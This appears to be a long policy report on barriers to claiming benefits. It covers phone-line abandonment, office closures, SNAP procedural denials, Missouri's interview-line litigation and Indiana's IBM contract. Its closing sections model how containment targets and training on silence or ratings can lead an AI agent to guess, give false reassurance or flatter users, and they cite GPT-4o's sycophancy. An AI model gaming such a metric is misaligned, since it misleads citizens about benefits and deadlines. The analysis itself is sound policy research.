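Hang-ups in the queue are easier to interpret, because most of these callers have already chosen to wait for a member of staff. In Australia, they waited an average of 9 minutes and 42 seconds before hanging up. In Britain, callers to the benefits department's in-house lines abandoned 5.3 million calls in the queue in 2023–24, or 23 percent of the calls that joined a queue. On the lines that contractors run for the department, the share was 6 percent. The National Audit Office notes that some callers may have heard what they needed in a recorded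 message while waiting.

The auditors' figures on waiting time give a way to test that explanation. Callers spent 652 years in total waiting on the in-house lines and 102 years on the contractors' lines, which works out at about 15 minutes per queued call in-house and under 3 minutes for the contractors. Dividing the number of hang-ups by the time spent waiting gives about 1.5 hang-ups per 100 minutes in-house and 2.2 for the contractors. (Researchers who model phone queues use the same ratio to estimate how patient callers are.)

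These rates are close enough to suggest that longer waits explain most of the gap between 23 and 6 percent. If callers hung up mainly because of recordings, the contractors' lines should have had the higher abandonment rate, because they take the simpler questions. Recordings may explain why the contractors' callers hung up at a slightly higher rate per minute of waiting. This test can't show what happened to people who left before joining a queue.

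HMRC has more direct evidence because it surveys some callers who heard a "deflection" message, which tells them to use a digital service instead. Only 28 percent were satisfied, compared with 63 percent of callers who spoke to an adviser. About a third of HMRC's calls ended after a deflection message in 2023–24. Some messages let callers stay on the line, while others end the call. Satisfaction isn't the same as resolution, and some dissatisfied callers may have found the answer online later, but HMRC couldn't say how many did.

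HMRC's digital assistant, a chatbot, has a similar gap. In 2022–23, 66 percent of its users didn't ask to chat with an adviser. The auditors tested it with 53 routine tax questions and found that about half would probably need an adviser. If real users asked similar questions, at least 16 percent of users needed an adviser and left without asking for one. The test wasn't designed to match what people ask, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

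Abandonment is often harder to detect in text conversations than in phone calls, where hanging up ends the call. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020) points out that people can abandon a chat queue silently. The chat window may stay open for an hour after the person has left.

Hang-ups also improve an agency's other figures. Each person who leaves the queue shortens the wait for everyone behind them. In one busy call centre described in *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems*, losing 3.1 percent of callers cut the average wait from 8.8 seconds to 3.7. The drop could be far larger on a benefit line with much longer waits. Some agencies also leave early hang-ups out of their success rate. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Improving IRS Telephone Service*, the IRS reported an 87.6 percent level of service in the 2024 filing season although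 staff answered only 32.1 percent of calls, mainly because it excluded people who hung up before joining a queue.

Asking callers whether their question was answered would clear up much of this uncertainty. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Measuring the Taxpayer Experience* (2018) reported that the IRS then had no way for people to say whether an automated message had answered their question. The Advocate's research found that almost 40 percent of people who called the IRS felt that one call hadn't fully resolved their problem.

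### What advocates report

People who help others claim benefits contact the agency often enough to notice when problems take several calls to fix. In May 2026, two American groups surveyed advocates and representatives who deal frequently with SSA and received 187 responses from 34 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico. More than half of respondents had contacted SSA over 20 times in the previous six weeks.

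In *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), by the National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates and NOSSCR, nearly half of respondents said they could "rarely" or "never" resolve a client's issue with one contact. More than 70 percent said they couldn't usually do it in two or fewer. The groups didn't publish the full wording of these questions or say how many people they invited. The percentages are shares of respondents, not of issues, so they don't mean that 70 percent of clients' problems took three or more contacts.

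An advocate in Raleigh, North Carolina, described a claimant who died before receiving benefits SSA had awarded. Eighteen months after the award, SSA still hadn't paid the surviving child, who had submitted the same form three times. On different calls, staff said the case had never been there, that SSA had already paid, and that nobody had worked on it.

Several respondents blamed the routing of calls. SSA sends some calls meant for a local field office to another office, where staff often can't act on the case. A respondent in Vermont acknowledged that waits might be falling but said "callers are not getting help once they get through." Staff may also have too little time to finish helping callers. Jessica LaPointe, who leads a union council of SSA employees, told Congress that managers were instructing staff to handle calls within five to six minutes, and she listed repeat callers among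 the results of poor coordination between offices (Rep. Larson's office's *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics* (2026)). The union was asking for money to hire more staff, so it had an interest in showing that service was poor.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 87 percent first contact resolution rate from SSA's own survey, but that survey includes callers with simple requests, while clients usually turn to advocates for problems they can't solve themselves. The advocates' most common reason for contacting SSA was to check on the form that names them as a claimant's representative, which a person acting alone never has to file.

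*In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse* (Savin, Freitag and Borus, 2026) reported similar problems from interviews with 52 benefits specialists at 32 organisations, which represent more than 8,000 people who claim or receive disability benefits. The interviews took place between July and September 2025, when SSA's average waits were falling. The specialists described callers "getting stuck in a loop" as the phone system sent them to offices that couldn't help.

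The researchers asked whether each problem was new, worse or long-standing, which somewhat reduces the risk of blaming old faults on recent changes. One of the researchers explained in Justice in Aging's *Navigating the Social Security Administration* that they chose representatives because people in constant contact with SSA could compare service before and after the changes. Interviews like these can show how someone ends up calling five times, but they can't show how common that is. The cases in this sample are again harder than average, since disability claims need far more evidence and contact than a change of address.

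Savin and colleagues recommend that SSA let callers bypass the AI phone system and stay on hold for the office they chose. They also recommend that SSA publish abandonment rates next to average waits for the national line. Doing so would have shown the roughly 23 million hang-ups and failed callbacks in fiscal 2025.

The study doesn't cover people without a representative, but the researchers think these people probably fare worse. They may make fewer repeat calls because their problems are simpler on average, or because they give up sooner. An advocate keeps calling because it is part of the job, but a claimant with the same problem might stop after the second call. SSA would then record fewer repeat contacts from the person who got less help.

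## Does difficulty in getting help change who receives benefits?

A claimant who gives up on the phone line might still get benefits by applying online, asking a relative for help or going to an office. To learn whether difficulty in getting help stops people from receiving benefits, researchers need to compare two similar groups, one of which had a harder time getting help. Office closures and randomised trials have made such comparisons possible for US disability benefits and for SNAP, the food assistance programme formerly called food stamps.

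### When the local office closes

People who claim disability benefits from Social Security can get help at a field office, where staff go through the forms and check requirements such as work history or income. Examiners at a separate state agency then make the medical decision. Closing a field office therefore makes it harder to apply without changing the medical rules or the examiners who use them.

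Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out*, used 118 SSA office closures since 2000 to measure the effect. Because SSA might have closed offices where claims were already falling, the researchers compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Applications in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the closures.

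After a closure, applications fell by 10 percent and the number of new recipients by 16 percent, compared with areas where closures came later. Both declines lasted at least two years.

The larger fall in recipients suggests that closures mostly deterred people who would have qualified. Each zip code lost about 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards a quarter, so roughly four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with about 55 percent of applications in the comparison areas. Some people may instead have applied with less help and lost claims they would otherwise have won, but they too would have missed out on benefits because help was harder to get.

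| Applicants | Fall in applications after a closure |
|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 14% |
| High school graduates | 7% |
| College graduates | 5% |
| Never won their claim | 5% |
| Won on appeal after a first refusal | 34% |
| Won first time, might recover | 17% |
| Won first time, unlikely to recover | 3% |

People with the most severe conditions mostly kept applying. Applications fell most among people whose claims succeed only on appeal. An employee's help with the forms and medical records probably matters most for these claims.

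Online claims rose by 14 percent as some people, mainly high school graduates, switched to the online form. But only about 7 percent of applications had come in online before, so the increase added roughly one application per 100, while total applications fell by ten per 100. Supplemental Security Income, the disability benefit for people with very little money, had no online form at the time. Applications for it fell by about 14 percent, twice the fall for the insurance benefit, which did have one. Deshpande and Li point out that applicants for the insurance benefit are also better off, so they may find other sources of help more easily.

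Distance mattered little. Applications also fell by 4.6 percent, and the number of recipients by 9.3 percent, in neighbouring areas where the nearest office stayed open but had to take on the closed office's work. In the areas that lost an office, the average walk-in wait at the nearest open one rose by about five minutes and processing time by three days, which the researchers use as rough indicators of congestion. They attribute 54 percent of the fall in applications to congestion, 4 percent to driving distance and the rest to other costs of switching offices. This split needs more assumptions than the main result because all three changes happened at once, but it is consistent with the falls in neighbouring areas. Congestion also affects people who phone.

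Whether the closures did harm overall depends on who should get disability benefits. Under the government's standard, Deshpande and Li estimate that the social costs were 5.4 times the benefits. If only people with the most severe conditions deserved support, the closures would be a net gain.

### Telling people and helping them

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-up and Targeting*, tested whether a letter is enough for people who don't know about a benefit. Their study included 30,000 older people who probably qualified for SNAP but didn't receive it. They randomly assigned people to get nothing, information that they probably qualified, or the same information with an offer of help in applying.

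| Group | Enrolled within nine months | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 6% | |
| Information | 11% | 5 points |
| Information and an offer of help | 18% | 12 points |

The offer of help more than doubled the effect of the information. Since the 18 percent rate covers everyone offered help, including people who ignored the offer, the help may have made a bigger difference to those who used it. But 82 percent of the people offered help hadn't enrolled after nine months. Some may not have qualified after all, and others may not have wanted food assistance.

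Both interventions made it easier to apply, and the people who enrolled because of them were less needy on average. They received lower benefits and were less sick than the average person who enrolled without an intervention. This seems to contradict the study of office closures, which mainly shut out people who qualified and affected those with little education most.

Both results can be right, because different obstacles stop different people. Deshpande and Li also describe an experiment in Indonesia that required households to apply for a welfare programme in person instead of enrolling them automatically. This mostly screened out households with higher incomes. A long queue may deter someone with a job, while a difficult form may deter someone who reads poorly. An agency therefore can't assume that the people who gave up needed the money least, or that they needed it most.

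### Denied without a decision on entitlement

An agency can also deny applicants without determining whether they qualify. *SNAP Work Requirements, Administrative Burden, and Procedural Denials* (Cook, Cox and East, 2026) defines a procedural denial as one that results from something like missing paperwork rather than ineligibility. An eligible applicant can therefore lose the benefit because of an unfinished step, such as an interview that never took place.

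These denials can far outnumber findings of ineligibility. NBER's *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption* gives the outcomes of SNAP applications in Los Angeles in 2018 and 2019:

| Outcome | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Approved | 43.5% |
| Denied: missed interview | 33.7% |
| Denied: no proof of income | 8.3% |
| Denied: other reasons | 8.0% |
| Denied: ineligible | 6.5% |

The county denied five applicants for missing an interview for every one it found ineligible. The table can't show how many of those who missed interviews were entitled to benefits. Someone may miss an interview because she has found a job and no longer needs the benefit, or because the county called while she was at work.

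Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, tested the effect of easier interviews in an experiment with 65,000 Los Angeles applicants. Some applicants could start the interview themselves by phoning at a convenient time. Access to these flexible interviews raised approvals by 6 percentage points and doubled the number of early approvals.

Applicants still had to qualify, so the extra approvals went to people who would otherwise have gone without benefits, at least for a time. If applicants under the usual process had the outcomes in the table, the extra 6 points would equal about a sixth of those who missed interviews. Some of the other five-sixths may also have been eligible but struggled with the flexible interviews too.

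The effect on long-term participation was smaller, at just over 2 points. Many people who missed out at first probably reapplied successfully, while some of those approved early later left the programme. Moynihan, one of the researchers, reports in *Making SNAP Interviews More Flexible Increases Take-up* that a second randomised experiment in Boulder, Colorado, also found that flexible interviews improved access.

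Existing recipients can lose SNAP in the same way when they have to prove that they still qualify. In *Program Recertification Costs*, Homonoff and Somerville compared households whose interviews were early in the month with those whose interviews were late. A late interview left households less time to reschedule if they missed it, and made them over 20 percent less likely to keep their benefits. Households that lost benefits for this reason went without an average of $600 over the next year. The losses varied widely because many households re-enrolled quickly while others stayed off the programme for much longer.

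A later approval doesn't undo all the damage from a procedural denial. In *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access*, Homonoff, Lee and Meckel linked SNAP records to credit reports and found that procedural denials lowered credit scores and increased debt and missed payments, none of which would appear in a phone log.

### Missouri's interview line

Like Los Angeles, Missouri let SNAP applicants phone for an interview when it suited them. In the flexible interviews Moynihan describes, applicants also have a scheduled time. But Missouri had a federal waiver from scheduling interviews, so most applicants depended on getting through by phone, and the state had too few people to answer.

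The evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Holmes v. Knodell*, decided in May 2024, shows how a busy phone line could turn into a denial:

1. After someone applied, the state's Department of Social Services sent a letter telling them to phone within five days.
2. The department's software also called most applicants once, the next day. If they answered but had no time for an interview, it never tried again. If they did have time, they could end up on hold.
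3. When an applicant phoned and the queue was over its limit, the software added two hours to the estimated wait. If the total ran past closing time, it played a recorded message and ended the call.
4. If 30 days passed without an interview, the department's system automatically denied the application, however often the applicant had tried.

With these settings, the line could turn away a caller at 3:15 p.m. whose estimated wait was 50 minutes, because 50 minutes plus two hours runs past the 6:00 p.m. closing time. She would probably have reached someone at 4:05 p.m. In the first half of 2023, the line routinely began turning callers away by 2:00 p.m.

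In July 2023, callers to the interview line waited an average of over 50 minutes, and the software turned away 64,053 calls. More than half of that month's denials were for missed interviews. Over the whole year, the department denied almost 60,000 applications, including renewals, for missed interviews (the order misprints the figure as "60,0000"). The department had estimated that it would need about 400 people working only on interview calls to meet the private industry standard. It had 200 to 300, who also handled other calls, online chats and texts.

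Early in 2023 the department changed the recorded message to suggest live chat, the website or a local office instead of asking people to call back later. The department then began labelling these calls "redirected" rather than "deflected", although the callers were no closer to an interview.

Denise Davis, one of the people who sued, tried the chat twice, and both times it directed her back to the phone line. The department's chatbot could book phone appointments, but a better one would only have filled the available slots faster. The state offered only 15 appointments an hour for all purposes, or 180 over a 12-hour day, while the daily list of applicants for the software to call usually had between 1,300 and 2,500 people.

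Mary Holmes, who has throat cancer and no internet access, applied in January 2022. On one call she heard that 472 people were ahead of her, and she waited two hours without reaching anyone. In February, the department denied her application for failure to interview. It approved her in March 2023, after she had sued. In court, the state didn't dispute that both women had been eligible when they applied, so they went without benefits because they hadn't been interviewed, not because they were ineligible. It's unknown whether the same is true of all 60,000 denials, because the department never assessed those applications on their merits.

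### The ruling and what followed

The district court ruled for the plaintiffs on all their claims. In May 2025, Judge Douglas Harpool wrote that the department had made "no progress" in the year since, KCUR (2025) reported. In March 2025, the average wait was 49 minutes and 37 seconds and the line turned away 50,488 calls, according to *Federal Court Orders Missouri to Take Remedial Action to Improve SNAP Program* by NCLEJ, a legal advocacy centre that represented the plaintiffs. The line turned away fewer calls than in July 2023, but the wait was much the same.

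The judge ordered the state to answer 90 percent of callers within 20 minutes and to reject no more than 20 percent of applications for failure to interview. The second target is unusual because it measures what happened to the application, not just the call.

Missouri appealed. Its lawyer argued that the individual plaintiffs now had their benefits and that the department was still making changes after reopening its offices after the pandemic, according to Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit*. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit gave each side part of what it wanted in *Holmes v. Bax* (2026).

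| Claim | District court, 2024 | Appeals court, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The state denied food aid without due process | Agreed | Agreed for Holmes and Davis |
| The state broke federal SNAP law | Agreed | Reversed, because individuals can't sue under these provisions |
| The state failed to accommodate disabilities | Agreed for Holmes and Andrew Dallas | Agreed for Dallas only, because Holmes hadn't asked for an accommodation |

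Missouri had argued that people could challenge a denial at a later hearing. The Eighth Circuit judged this inadequate because qualified applicants need the benefit to buy essential food in the meantime. It also judged that giving applicants real access to an interview would cost comparatively little.

But the appeals court cancelled the statewide order, including both targets. The lower court hadn't considered whether another legal remedy would be enough, and its order went well beyond what the three individual plaintiffs needed. The case has gone back to the lower court, which may issue a narrower order. The ruling that Missouri violated Holmes's and Davis's rights stands, but it doesn't require the state to shorten waits for everyone else.

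Missouri applicants have had more steps to complete since 1 October 2026, when the state began reviewing documents on housing costs, childcare expenses and assets, according to KCUR's *Missourians now have more paperwork to qualify for SNAP benefits* (2026). The Sedalia Democrat's *Missouri adds new paperwork requirements to food assistance as federal penalties loom* describes Dallas, who has epilepsy and had already asked the department for help understanding its letters. He received a notice about his food assistance in September and struggled with it. Cunningham's *More Missourians need SNAP benefits* (2026) reported that by late November more Missourians were seeking SNAP but fewer were being approved. Advocates suspect that the paperwork is keeping out eligible people. The timing is consistent with that, but the state may also be turning down more people who don't qualify, and approval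 figures alone can't show how much each contributes.

### Why take-up is hard to measure

Agencies know fairly exactly how many people they pay, but to work out take-up they also have to count those they should be paying.

For a benefit with an income test, analysts usually estimate how many people qualify by applying the benefit's rules to households' survey answers and scaling up to the whole population. The estimate depends on how well people remember and report their income, and on whether the survey covers everything in the rules. For SNAP in Missouri, analysts would want the same details of housing costs, childcare and assets that the state now asks applicants to document. They also have to decide how to count someone who qualified for only two months of the year.

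Suppose an agency pays a benefit to 700,000 people and estimates that a million are entitled, give or take 10 percent.

| People entitled | Take-up | People missing out |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 78% | 200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 300,000 |
| 1,100,000 | 64% | 400,000 |

A fairly modest error in the estimate doubles the calculated number of people missing out. If the agency introduced an AI agent that raised take-up by two percentage points, it would be unable to distinguish that improvement from error in the estimate.

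Entitlement to disability benefits is even harder to measure, because an ordinary survey can't establish who would pass a medical assessment. Deshpande and Li note that the US government doesn't collect data on health or disability status outside the claims process. They measured changes in the number of recipients in similar areas, so they didn't need to know how many people were entitled. The SNAP trials also avoided the problem by comparing randomly chosen groups, which should each contain about the same share of entitled people, even if nobody knows what that share is.

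### Would an AI agent help or hinder?

The closures, letters and interview rules affected people's benefits, so the way people get help matters. But an AI agent could make help easier or harder to get, and these studies can't show which.

If congestion caused half the fall in disability applications, an AI agent that took simple questions off the phone line could help a lot, even for people who never use it, because someone who only wants a payment date would no longer be ahead in the queue of someone who needs help with an appeal. How much it helps depends on what the agency does with the time saved.

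In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people entitled to a benefit who need help with a claim, 80 percent of those who reach staff end up with the benefit, compared with 50 percent of those who use only an AI agent and 30 percent of those who get no help.

| | Reach staff | Use only the AI agent | Get no help | Receive the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agent | 600 | 0 | 400 | 600 |
| AI agent added | 600 | 400 | 0 | 680 |
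| AI agent added, staff halved | 300 | 700 | 0 | 590 |

In the last row everyone gets an answer, yet slightly fewer people receive the benefit than when 400 got no help. But if 52 percent of the AI agent's users received the benefit instead of 50, the agency could halve its staff and pay about as many people as before. It might do better still by assigning the remaining staff to the people who need them most.

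The real success rates would depend heavily on what the AI agent can do. A chatbot that explains the rules is closer to the letter in the SNAP trial than to the offer of help. It may achieve less than the letter did, because it has to wait for someone to ask, whereas the letter told particular people that they probably qualified. In their review of earlier research, Deshpande and Li report large effects from intensive help and automatic enrolment, but small or no effects from modest changes such as electronic filing. An AI agent that went through the form with someone, chased missing documents and noticed an approaching deadline would be much closer to intensive help.

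Even a capable AI agent may be unable to resolve a case when a step requires a person. In both Los Angeles and Missouri, applicants needed an interview with a caseworker, and an agent that explains the interview well won't prevent a denial if no caseworker is available to conduct it.

Kern Family Health Care's voice agent phones members about renewing Medicaid without waiting for them to ask. The plan gives a 94.9 percent renewal rate, but no rate for similar members who got no call. The calls would have raised renewals by about 1 percentage point if 94 percent of members would have renewed anyway, or by about 10 points if 85 percent would have. A randomised test would show how much difference the calls make.

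### Who gains from a service that never closes

Missouri's phone line was open from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays. An applicant who works those hours could gain a lot from an AI agent that answers at 9 p.m., provided it can do more than tell her to call back the next day. It couldn't take her SNAP application, because federal officials didn't allow Missouri to accept applications by phone, but it could arrange for the state to mail her a form. Holmes called three times in one week to request a form, but the automated menu had no option for that, and she eventually paid a relative to drive her to an office. Even a fairly basic voice agent could have saved her the trip by taking her request.

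Disability can make automation more or less useful. James Shelton, who has very limited sight, used a screen reader and had repeatedly asked Missouri to send its notices electronically, according to evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri. Written chat might suit him better than paper or a trip to the office. Dallas sometimes couldn't get past the menu's language prompts. He might do better with an agent that lets him explain the problem in his own words and goes through a letter as many times as he needs, but he might also find a talkative agent as confusing as the menu.

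The menu gave callers no way to ask for an accommodation. An AI agent could fix this by recognising such requests, but someone would still have to act on them. The department understood Dallas's note in 2021 as a request for help, yet it posted him his renewal papers in 2023 without offering any.

People who don't speak English well might benefit most from an AI agent, since a language model can switch languages without an interpreter. The closure study provides little evidence on this. Applications fell by 11 percent among people who didn't speak English and 6 percent among those who did, but the second estimate is so imprecise that the true change could be anywhere from a 25 percent fall to a 13 percent rise. An agency would also have to check the AI agent's answers in each language, because staff could miss an error in Vietnamese for months that they would notice in English.

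People with complicated claims face the clearest risk. After an office closed, applications fell most among those who would have won only on appeal, while the growth in online claims came mainly from high school graduates. The people who switch easily to a new channel may not be those who lose most when the old one closes. If an agency moved staff away from difficult claims because its AI agent handled simple ones well, the average result could improve while people with difficult claims did worse.

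Longer hours also don't help with every obstacle. Davis spent two weeks in hospital with kidney failure, without her phone, while trying to get SNAP. An AI agent available all night would not have helped her then unless the agency had also let it extend her deadline.

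## When does a containment target reward turning people away?

Containment is the share of conversations that end without involving staff. An agency that pays its supplier by containment pays as much for a wrong answer that the citizen believes as for a right one. A small model shows when this makes the supplier's interest conflict with the citizen's.

### A fee for every conversation that ends without staff

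Suppose an agency pays its supplier a fee *p* for each conversation that ends without staff, and nothing for a handoff. The AI agent can either answer a question or pass the person on. Its answer is right with probability *q*. After a wrong answer, the person comes back with probability *r*, and the supplier then loses the fee. The supplier's expected pay for answering is:

p[q + (1 − q)(1 − r)]

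The first term in the brackets covers right answers, and the second covers wrong answers after which the person never returns. A handoff earns no reward, so answering earns more unless every answer is wrong and everyone comes back.

Suppose a right answer is worth 100 to the citizen and a handoff 70, because staff can help but she has to wait for them. A wrong answer is worth −200, since she may miss a deadline or spend money she later has to repay. If the agent's answer is right with probability *q*, it is worth 100*q* − 200(1 − *q*) to her on average, which is more than 70 only if *q* is above 0.9.

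If the AI agent is right 60 percent of the time and 20 percent of people return after a wrong answer, the two sides want opposite things:

| | Supplier expects | Citizen expects |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent answers | 0.92p | −20 |
| The AI agent hands off | 0 | 70 |

With these numbers, the supplier also has little reason to improve the answers. Raising accuracy from 60 to 70 percent would improve the citizen's expected result from −20 to 10, but would raise the supplier's expected pay only from 0.92*p* to 0.94*p*. If the supplier instead made the agency harder to contact again and halved the share of people who return, its expected pay would rise to 0.96*p*, but the citizen would be no better off.

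The model leaves out some restraints on real suppliers. A supplier wants the agency to renew its contract, and it may not control handoffs at all if the agency writes the handoff rules.

### Paying for handoffs and charging for errors

If the agency tries to fix this by paying the full fee for handoffs as well as answers, the supplier never loses by handing off and may send everyone to staff. Intercom limits this problem by charging only for handoffs that the operator planned. The table shows how accurate the AI agent would have to be before the supplier preferred answering to handing off. The right threshold for the citizen is 90 percent.

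| What the agency pays | If 20% return after a wrong answer | If 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| *p* if contained, nothing for a handoff | Any accuracy | Any accuracy |
| *p* if contained, 0.98*p* for a handoff | 90% | 80% |
| *p* if the answer is correct, nothing for a handoff | Any accuracy above zero | Any accuracy above zero |
| *p* if the answer is correct, 0.9*p* for a handoff | 90% | 90% |
| *p* if contained, minus an average of 9.8*p* per wrong answer | 90% | 90% |

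If the agency checks answers and pays only for correct ones, a supplier still earns more by guessing than by handing off the inquiry, even if only one guess in ten is right. The handoff fee in the second row can work, but only if the agency knows how many people return after a wrong answer. The last two rules hardly depend on that number, though both need someone to check answers.

A penalty would have to be large because reviewers see few of the conversations. At Intercom's price of $0.99, if reviewers checked one conversation in 20 and caught every error, the penalty would have to be about $194 for each wrong answer they found. Paying the supplier half the usual fee for each handoff would cut that penalty to about $95. A supplier might refuse these terms or raise its price to cover the risk.

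### Rewarding the part of the job that shows up in the log

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. If an unmeasured task matters enough, and the worker would do some of it without a bonus, the employer can do best by paying a fixed wage. Teachers are the usual example, since a bonus for test scores may lead them to neglect what the test leaves out.

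Agencies that set a containment target for a benefit line usually don't measure the accuracy of its answers. Human staff face similar pressure. When the Canada Revenue Agency scored its phone staff, it gave short calls and keeping to schedule about five times as much weight as accuracy and completeness.

A clearer help page can improve both accuracy and containment. The two conflict mainly when the AI agent is unsure, because guessing raises containment even though a handoff would protect the citizen. Holmström and Milgrom's result suggests that an agency that can't check answers should consider paying a flat monthly fee instead of a fee per contained conversation. A flat fee removes the reward for guessing, but also the reward for doing anything well, so the agency needs some other way to hold the supplier to account.

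### Indiana's contract with IBM

Indiana tried to automate welfare eligibility long before today's AI agents existed. People answered the phones in its call centres, and the automation was mostly online applications, scanned documents and a computerised task queue. The case is relevant here because the contract included numerical measures of the contractor's performance, and researchers later measured how enrolment changed.

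Indiana's old welfare system had problems. In the appeals court opinion *State v. Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp*, Vaidik (2014) wrote that analysts had found people made more than two million unnecessary trips a year to welfare offices. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should Not Block Welfare Modernization in Indiana*, which argued for the modernization project, reported that 48 percent of recipients had difficulty contacting a caseworker. In December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM. The new system started in 12 counties in October 2007 and had reached 59 of the state's 92 by May 2008.

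Before IBM's system, caseworkers guided particular families through their applications. Under the new system, workers took tasks from a queue, and applicants spoke to a different person each time they called. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes overwhelmed call centres and a low tolerance for mistakes on forms. Denial notices didn't specify the mistake.

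Unlike the model above, Indiana's contract with IBM didn't pay the company for each call it kept away from staff. The contract's weakness was its small penalties for missed service levels. The state paid IBM about $437 million over three years, or roughly $12 million a month. Pillsbury, a law firm that drew lessons from the case for other buyers, put the penalties at $500 to $5,000 a month, so even the highest was about 0.04 percent of an average month's payment. Pillsbury argued that penalties this small can do more harm than having none, because they lead the supplier to think the measure doesn't matter.

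Missing a major rollout milestone cost IBM at least $150,000, 30 times the highest of those penalties. IBM therefore had a much stronger financial reason to switch counties over on schedule than to process applications on time. According to Justice David (2016), in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, the contract's measures for processing accuracy were due to start only once the system covered the whole state, which never happened.

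The trial judge found that IBM consistently met 19 of 24 key indicators, including system availability, document scanning and performance reporting. Timeliness was among those it missed, and the contract gave it no more weight than the others. Judged only by the number of targets met, the project would have looked mostly successful, even though the state estimated that IBM had processed as many as 80,000 of a million applications late over the 12 months measured.

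Wu and Meyer cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's account of call-centre workers who had fallen so far behind that they sometimes recommended early denials to make their work appear timely. A denial closes an application just as an approval does. The applicants then had to reapply or appeal, which could take months. This is the closest parallel in Indiana to an AI agent that ends conversations to raise its score, but Wu and Meyer don't say how many denials were made this way.

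The state's lawsuit included the case of a woman who missed an interview to renew her benefits because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She had phoned the call centre to explain, but she lost her Medicaid and then her food assistance. A measure of calls answered would have counted that call as a success.

### What the courts decided

Indiana ended the contract in 2009, less than three years in, and the two sides sued each other.

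| Year | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Trial court | IBM had not materially breached the contract, and the state owed it about $62.7 million |
| 2014 | Court of Appeals | IBM had materially breached it by failing to provide timely services |
| 2016 | Indiana Supreme Court | IBM's failures, taken together, were a material breach |
| 2019 | Indiana Supreme Court | IBM owed the state about $78.2 million after offsets |

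The trial judge had found that IBM, though it missed the timeliness targets, met its obligations by paying the penalties. The Supreme Court rejected this because the contract kept the state's right to terminate even if IBM paid. An agency that buys an AI agent could keep the same right in its contract, so that the supplier can't treat the penalty for bad answers as a running cost. Pillsbury suggested letting the customer terminate if the supplier misses a service level three months in a row.

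The trial judge also credited the project with less fraud, lower administrative costs and easier access to applications. The Supreme Court accepted that the state had benefited but held that these gains didn't cancel IBM's failures. It also held that the recession and floods that had increased IBM's workload didn't excuse the company, since the contract let IBM ask for changes or relief and it hadn't done so.

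None of the courts decided whether IBM had denied people benefits to improve its figures. The damages also don't measure what applicants lost. In *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (David, 2019), the court upheld damages of $128 million before offsets. Of that, $125 million covered the state's added costs in moving to a replacement system with more face-to-face help. Justice Slaughter, who dissented in part, agreed that IBM had breached the contract but blamed most of those costs on the state's choice of a more expensive system.

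### Who lost benefits in Indiana

Because the rollout stopped partway, Wu and Meyer could compare the 59 counties that IBM's system reached with those it didn't. They left out the two most populous counties, which were unlike any of the 59. Food assistance enrolment had moved in parallel in the two groups for many years before the rollout. The table shows the difference that emerged afterwards. TANF is cash assistance for poor families with children.

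| Programme | After one year | Average over three years | After six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | −15% | −10% | −3% (could be chance) |
| TANF | −24% | −19% | No difference |
| Medicaid | −4% | −3% | −2% |

TANF recipients had to prove their eligibility most often, usually every six months, while Medicaid recipients did so once a year. This seems to explain much of the difference between the programmes. Even among people who received both SNAP and Medicaid when the rollout began, SNAP enrolment fell by 4.2 percent and Medicaid enrolment by only 0.4 percent.

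The system mainly put off better-off people among new SNAP applicants, but it pushed out those in greater need among people already receiving SNAP. People who left the programme in IBM's counties had incomes about 8 percent lower than those who left elsewhere, and they were more likely to be disabled. This may help explain why studies disagree about who gives up when help is hard to get, since some look at new applicants and others at people renewing a benefit.

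Some of those who left may no longer have qualified, and the state said the project had reduced fraud. But ineligible people would tend to have higher incomes, not lower ones, so a crackdown on fraud probably doesn't explain most of the departures. The estimates also cover everything IBM changed at once, including the loss of personal caseworkers. They show how much damage badly run automation can do, but they don't isolate the effect of the performance measures.

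### Tuning an AI agent on silence

In Indiana, people decided which applications to deny, but an AI agent could learn to turn people away without anyone deciding that it should. Developers can train a language model by scoring its conversations and making high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If a conversation scores a point only when the person sends no further message, training will favour whatever makes people stop writing.

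Suppose a woman asks why her housing payment has fallen, and the developers test three ways of replying on many similar questions. The figures are invented.

| Reply | Person sends no further message | Person learns the real reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which letter she received, then explains it | 60% | 80% |
| Gives a general explanation and a link | 85% | 40% |
| Says that the agency is reviewing payments and she needn't do anything | 95% | 20% |

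Training on silence would favour the third reply, which is the least useful, and discourage clarifying questions, because each one invites another message. A manager who tries several sets of instructions and keeps the one with the highest containment selects for the same behaviour without any training. This may be the more likely route at an agency that buys a finished product.

Satisfaction scores would penalise an agent for being curt. But people usually give a score before they know how their inquiry will turn out, so the scores reward good news as well as good answers. "Your payment won't change" will probably score better than "you may have to repay $900", whichever is true.

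There is evidence that language models respond to such signals. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes as a whole had probably weakened the signal that kept this behaviour in check. Before the release, tests with a small number of users had suggested that people liked the new version.

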